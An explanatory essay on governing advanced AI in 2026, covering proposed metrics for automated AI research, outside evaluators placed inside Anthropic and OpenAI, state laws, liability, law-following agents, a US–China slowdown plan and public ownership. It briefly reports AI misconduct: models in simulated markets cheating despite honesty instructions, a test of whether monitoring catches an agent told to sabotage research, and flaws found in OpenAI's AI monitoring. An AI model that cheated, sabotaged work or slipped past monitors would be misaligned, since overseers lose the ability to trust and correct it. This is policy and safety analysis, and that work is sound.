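AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine how they build their most advanced systems. Some proposals would slow the development of these systems, make someone pay when AI agents cause harm, or give the public a share of the profits. Most of the measures already in place apply only to a few AI developers, so very few of them cover a bank or hospital that hands its work to AI agents.

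### Reporting on automated AI research

AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so AI could take over most of their research without outsiders noticing. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what companies must measure. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much of the research AI does, how people supervise it and what goes wrong.

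*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Its central concept is the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen this gap, because AI systems produce more work for people to check. It could also narrow the gap, because companies can log and monitor everything an AI system does, which human staff would not accept.

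One of the 14 measures is the share of AI-produced work that later turns out to be faulty, broken down by how closely people oversaw it. Suppose 2% of reviewed code changes turn out to be faulty, compared with 6% of similar unreviewed changes. Review then prevents about two thirds of the faults, and the company can decide whether that is worth the staff time. For another measure, a company tells an AI agent to sabotage research in an isolated copy of the company's systems, then counts how often its monitoring detects the sabotage.

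Counting researchers or calculating compute's share of research spending is fairly easy, but tracking faults takes a lot of work. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report them to governments in confidence, perhaps only as industry totals.

Nobody has settled what should happen when a measure of automation gets too high. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish data on automation, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither has proposed a threshold that would trigger limits. The share of research that AI completes at Anthropic with only high-level supervision could rise from 26% to 60% without any rule requiring a response.

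### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress and made placing outside evaluators inside AI companies the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can black out narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR may object publicly to those redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

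Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly, because large banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

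OpenAI's version, announced in November, is narrower, although Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI chose four organisations and gave each a set task. One of them, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

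Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Resident evaluators can find problems. In a three-week pilot last summer, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

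But the evaluators who are meant to help people keep control of AI also hand work over to it. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). More staff would help, but evaluation is already expensive. The evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

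Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September and promised outside audits. They also agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks those controls and an independent board committee that oversees both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method.

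### What three states require

Three US states require large developers of the most advanced AI to take some of these measures (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026; Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

| State and law | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
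| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. For a company just above the threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to change a large developer's behavior. Bad publicity or a lawsuit might matter more. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

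The Illinois audits could become the strongest of these requirements, because a developer will no longer be the only judge of its own safety work. Their strength will depend largely on what the auditors have to examine. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, applies its main risk process to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases. An audit limited to such a framework could miss much of the automated research that worries Chan and colleagues.

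### Making someone pay

Liability could give companies a reason to check their agents' work. In the earlier example of a million daily decisions, checking them all becomes profitable once the company has to pay for more than two thirds of the damage its agents' mistakes would cause. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* therefore recommends liability rules that make companies pay for rare disasters as well as everyday errors.

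Liability does little to deter a company that can't pay. If the plant-sensor company has $50,000 in the bank and its battery burns down a block of flats, the victims will get almost nothing. Requiring companies to carry insurance, as many countries already do with drivers, would give victims an insurer to claim from. The insurer would also have a reason to ask who checks the agents, and to charge careless companies more.

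Many of an insurer's customers may use the same model, which makes their losses harder to insure because they could happen all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $10 million in a typical year and can plan for it. If the losses all happen together, it pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Insurers would have to limit how many customers rely on one model, or governments would have to cover the largest losses. Liability also works badly for harm that takes 20 years to appear, since the company responsible may no longer exist.

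People can't hold a company responsible for an AI agent's actions unless they can identify the company. A register could link each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper, and shops and banks could refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Registration would help trace who was responsible after a fraud, but it wouldn't guarantee that an agent was safe. A register that recorded every purchase would also reveal a great deal about the people who use the agents.

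### Agents that refuse illegal orders

As a more direct remedy, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their owners tell them to break it. An agent running a factory would refuse to dump waste in a river, and one working for an army would refuse to help with a coup. This could partly replace the protection that people now get from soldiers and officials who refuse illegal orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring this of the AI they use themselves.

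Instructions alone probably won't make AI agents follow the law, since all five models in Wang and colleagues' simulated markets sometimes tried to cheat despite instructions to be honest. Developers would have to train agents to follow the law and test whether they do so when breaking it is profitable. An owner with access to a model's weights might also retrain it so that it no longer follows the law.

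AI agents that follow the law could still do a lot of damage. Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating may not break competition law, because in many countries a violation requires some form of agreement. And a government that controls the legislature can make its own seizure of power legal, so agents would need to determine when a constitution or a court overrides a new law, and lawyers disagree about such cases.

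### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI, so that alignment research and public institutions could catch up. It expected to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and thought a pause by one company would mostly change who was ahead.

A joint pause needs agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. It also needs verification, because a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Verification is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic pointed out that countries have verified arms treaties before, but needed decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

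The political economist Andrew Hall thought the idea was less far-fetched than it would have seemed a short time ago, according to Outlook Business. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to save people from it. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said the company was promoting an option it didn't plan to take before selling its shares to the public. Anthropic's motives matter less if other developers and governments can check whether it has stopped.

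AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes in detail how such checks might work. It recommends a "Plan A", but puts the chance that something like it will happen at only 5% to 20%. Under the plan, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that this is feasible because few companies design or make such chips, and most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide.

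Both countries would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant people, and use those systems under heavy guard to work on alignment. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had 10 million, it could still hide 150,000, about nine times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. The project calculates that a secret programme with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

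Better software could shorten the time the deal would work. If efficiency kept doubling every six months, training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 100 in five years. Alexander accepts that the deal would fail once small computers were enough to train a dangerous system, which is one reason the plan is meant to finish within a decade or two.

Some critics said tracking chips on this scale would amount to a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* disputes this. A reader commenting on the plan raised what may be the more serious political problem, which is that politicians might not accept its reasoning in time, and if they did, they might simply take over the AI companies.

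The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would not depend on China taking similar steps. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and the magazine Reason objected in November that it would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Such a law would have to define how much help from AI to allow, since developers already use it in most of their research.

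Chan and colleagues suggest smaller steps that governments could prepare now. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, require companies to test research agents on isolated networks, and agree with data centres on how to halt particular research jobs in an emergency.

### The case against such powers

A government that can stop AI research can also choose which companies to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let officials slow every company except a favoured one. A government may also give little explanation. Anthropic's two most advanced models were withdrawn in June after the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, citing only undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The same powers could outlast the danger that justified them, or pass to a leader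 who wanted to use AI against opponents.

Delay also has victims, though they are harder to identify. If AI would have led to a treatment that saves 500,000 lives a year, a five-year pause results in 2.5 million deaths. Alexander adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, that well-aligned AI might reduce.

These are strong arguments against a ban with no end date and against powers that one official can use in secret. They are weaker against reporting rules, which don't stop any work, and against a pause with published triggers, court review and an expiry date. The argument from delay also depends on the alternative. Plan A's supporters expect far faster medical progress under their slowdown than most people expect without one, because very capable AI would still be in use throughout.

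### Keeping a stake

Even perfectly safe AI could leave most people without income or influence. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warned that AI could bring a change larger than the Industrial Revolution in far less time. Their statement, organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, called for policies that steer AI to complement people (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) and technology leaders such as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (Exame, 2026).

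The short statement doesn't claim that any particular policy would work. Its signers include Daron Acemoglu, who made the best-known low forecast of AI's effect on growth, so someone can agree that preparation is urgent without expecting explosive growth. Many economists still expect little change in employment. A month before the statement, half of the 16 economists in a Wall Street Journal survey expected no net effect on jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

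Public ownership is one way to spread the income. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Anthropic listed at a value of about $1.4 trillion, so a 5% public stake would be worth $70 billion. If it returned 5% a year, each American would receive roughly $10 a year. The payments could become large if AI companies grew enormously, and the stake would be much cheaper to buy before that growth. In Plan A the yearly payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, but those figures assume that the economy at times more than doubles in a year.

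A tax on compute would raise money sooner and could also protect some wages. If a translator competes with an AI system that uses $8 of compute an hour, and buyers bear all of a 50% tax, the system costs $12 an hour and the translator can charge up to $12 an hour. But customers pay more for translation, and companies have a reason to move their data centres abroad. Plan A tries to prevent the relocation by having countries jointly cap and trade the right to use compute, with the proceeds paying for the dividend.

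Payments alone leave people dependent on a government that may no longer need them, which is the danger in gradual disempowerment. Personally owned shares are probably harder to take away than a benefit that parliament sets each year. But they give people little control if founders keep most of the votes, as they do at Anthropic.

Another safeguard is to reserve some decisions for people, such as prison sentences, the use of lethal force and changes to the constitution. Waiting for a person takes time, so a country or company that does it may lose to one that doesn't. Reserving a decision also does little to keep people in control if the person approves whatever the AI system recommends. Governments could test for this by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong recommendation, as Anthropic did with its testers, and counting how many officials reject it.

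Plan A would eventually give AI the final say over some of the gravest decisions, including those about nuclear weapons, on the grounds that people might start a war or a coup. This would happen once people were very sure that AI was aligned, perhaps around 2040, and people would continue to run ordinary policy. Anyone who doubts that developers can ever be that sure about alignment will find this the most dangerous part of the plan.

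### Companies that only use AI

Suppose an insurer lets AI agents decide a million claims a year. It doesn't develop advanced AI, so the main duties in the three state laws don't apply to it. It hasn't signed the White House Accord, and no METR staff work in its office. The evaluators at Anthropic might find a fault in the model the insurer uses, but they won't see that the insurer has told its agents to refuse doubtful claims and has dismissed the staff who used to hear complaints.

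Such a company can be held liable if customers discover the mistake and can afford to sue. Reporting could also make it more accountable. The insurer could publish how many refusals people reviewed and how many it later reversed, much as Chan, Padarath and colleagues want AI developers to track faults by level of oversight. None of the main proposals for AI reporting would require it to publish these figures.

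The table rates each proposal by how much it would help if it worked as intended.

| Proposal | Work nobody checks | Misaligned AI or many systems failing together | Power in few hands | Lost income and influence | Covers companies that only use AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on AI research | Some | Some | Little | None | No |
| Resident evaluators | Some | Some | Little | None | No |
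| State laws | Little | Some | Little | None | No |
| Liability and insurance | Much | Little | Little | None | Yes |
| Registered agents | Little | Little | Little | None | Yes |
| Law-following AI | Little | Some | Much | None | Yes |
| Joint slowdown or ban | Little | Much | Could help or harm | Buys time | No |
| Public ownership and AI taxes | None | None | Some | Much for income, little for influence | Only through taxes |
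| Decisions reserved for people | Some | Some | Some | Some | Only if the law names their decisions |
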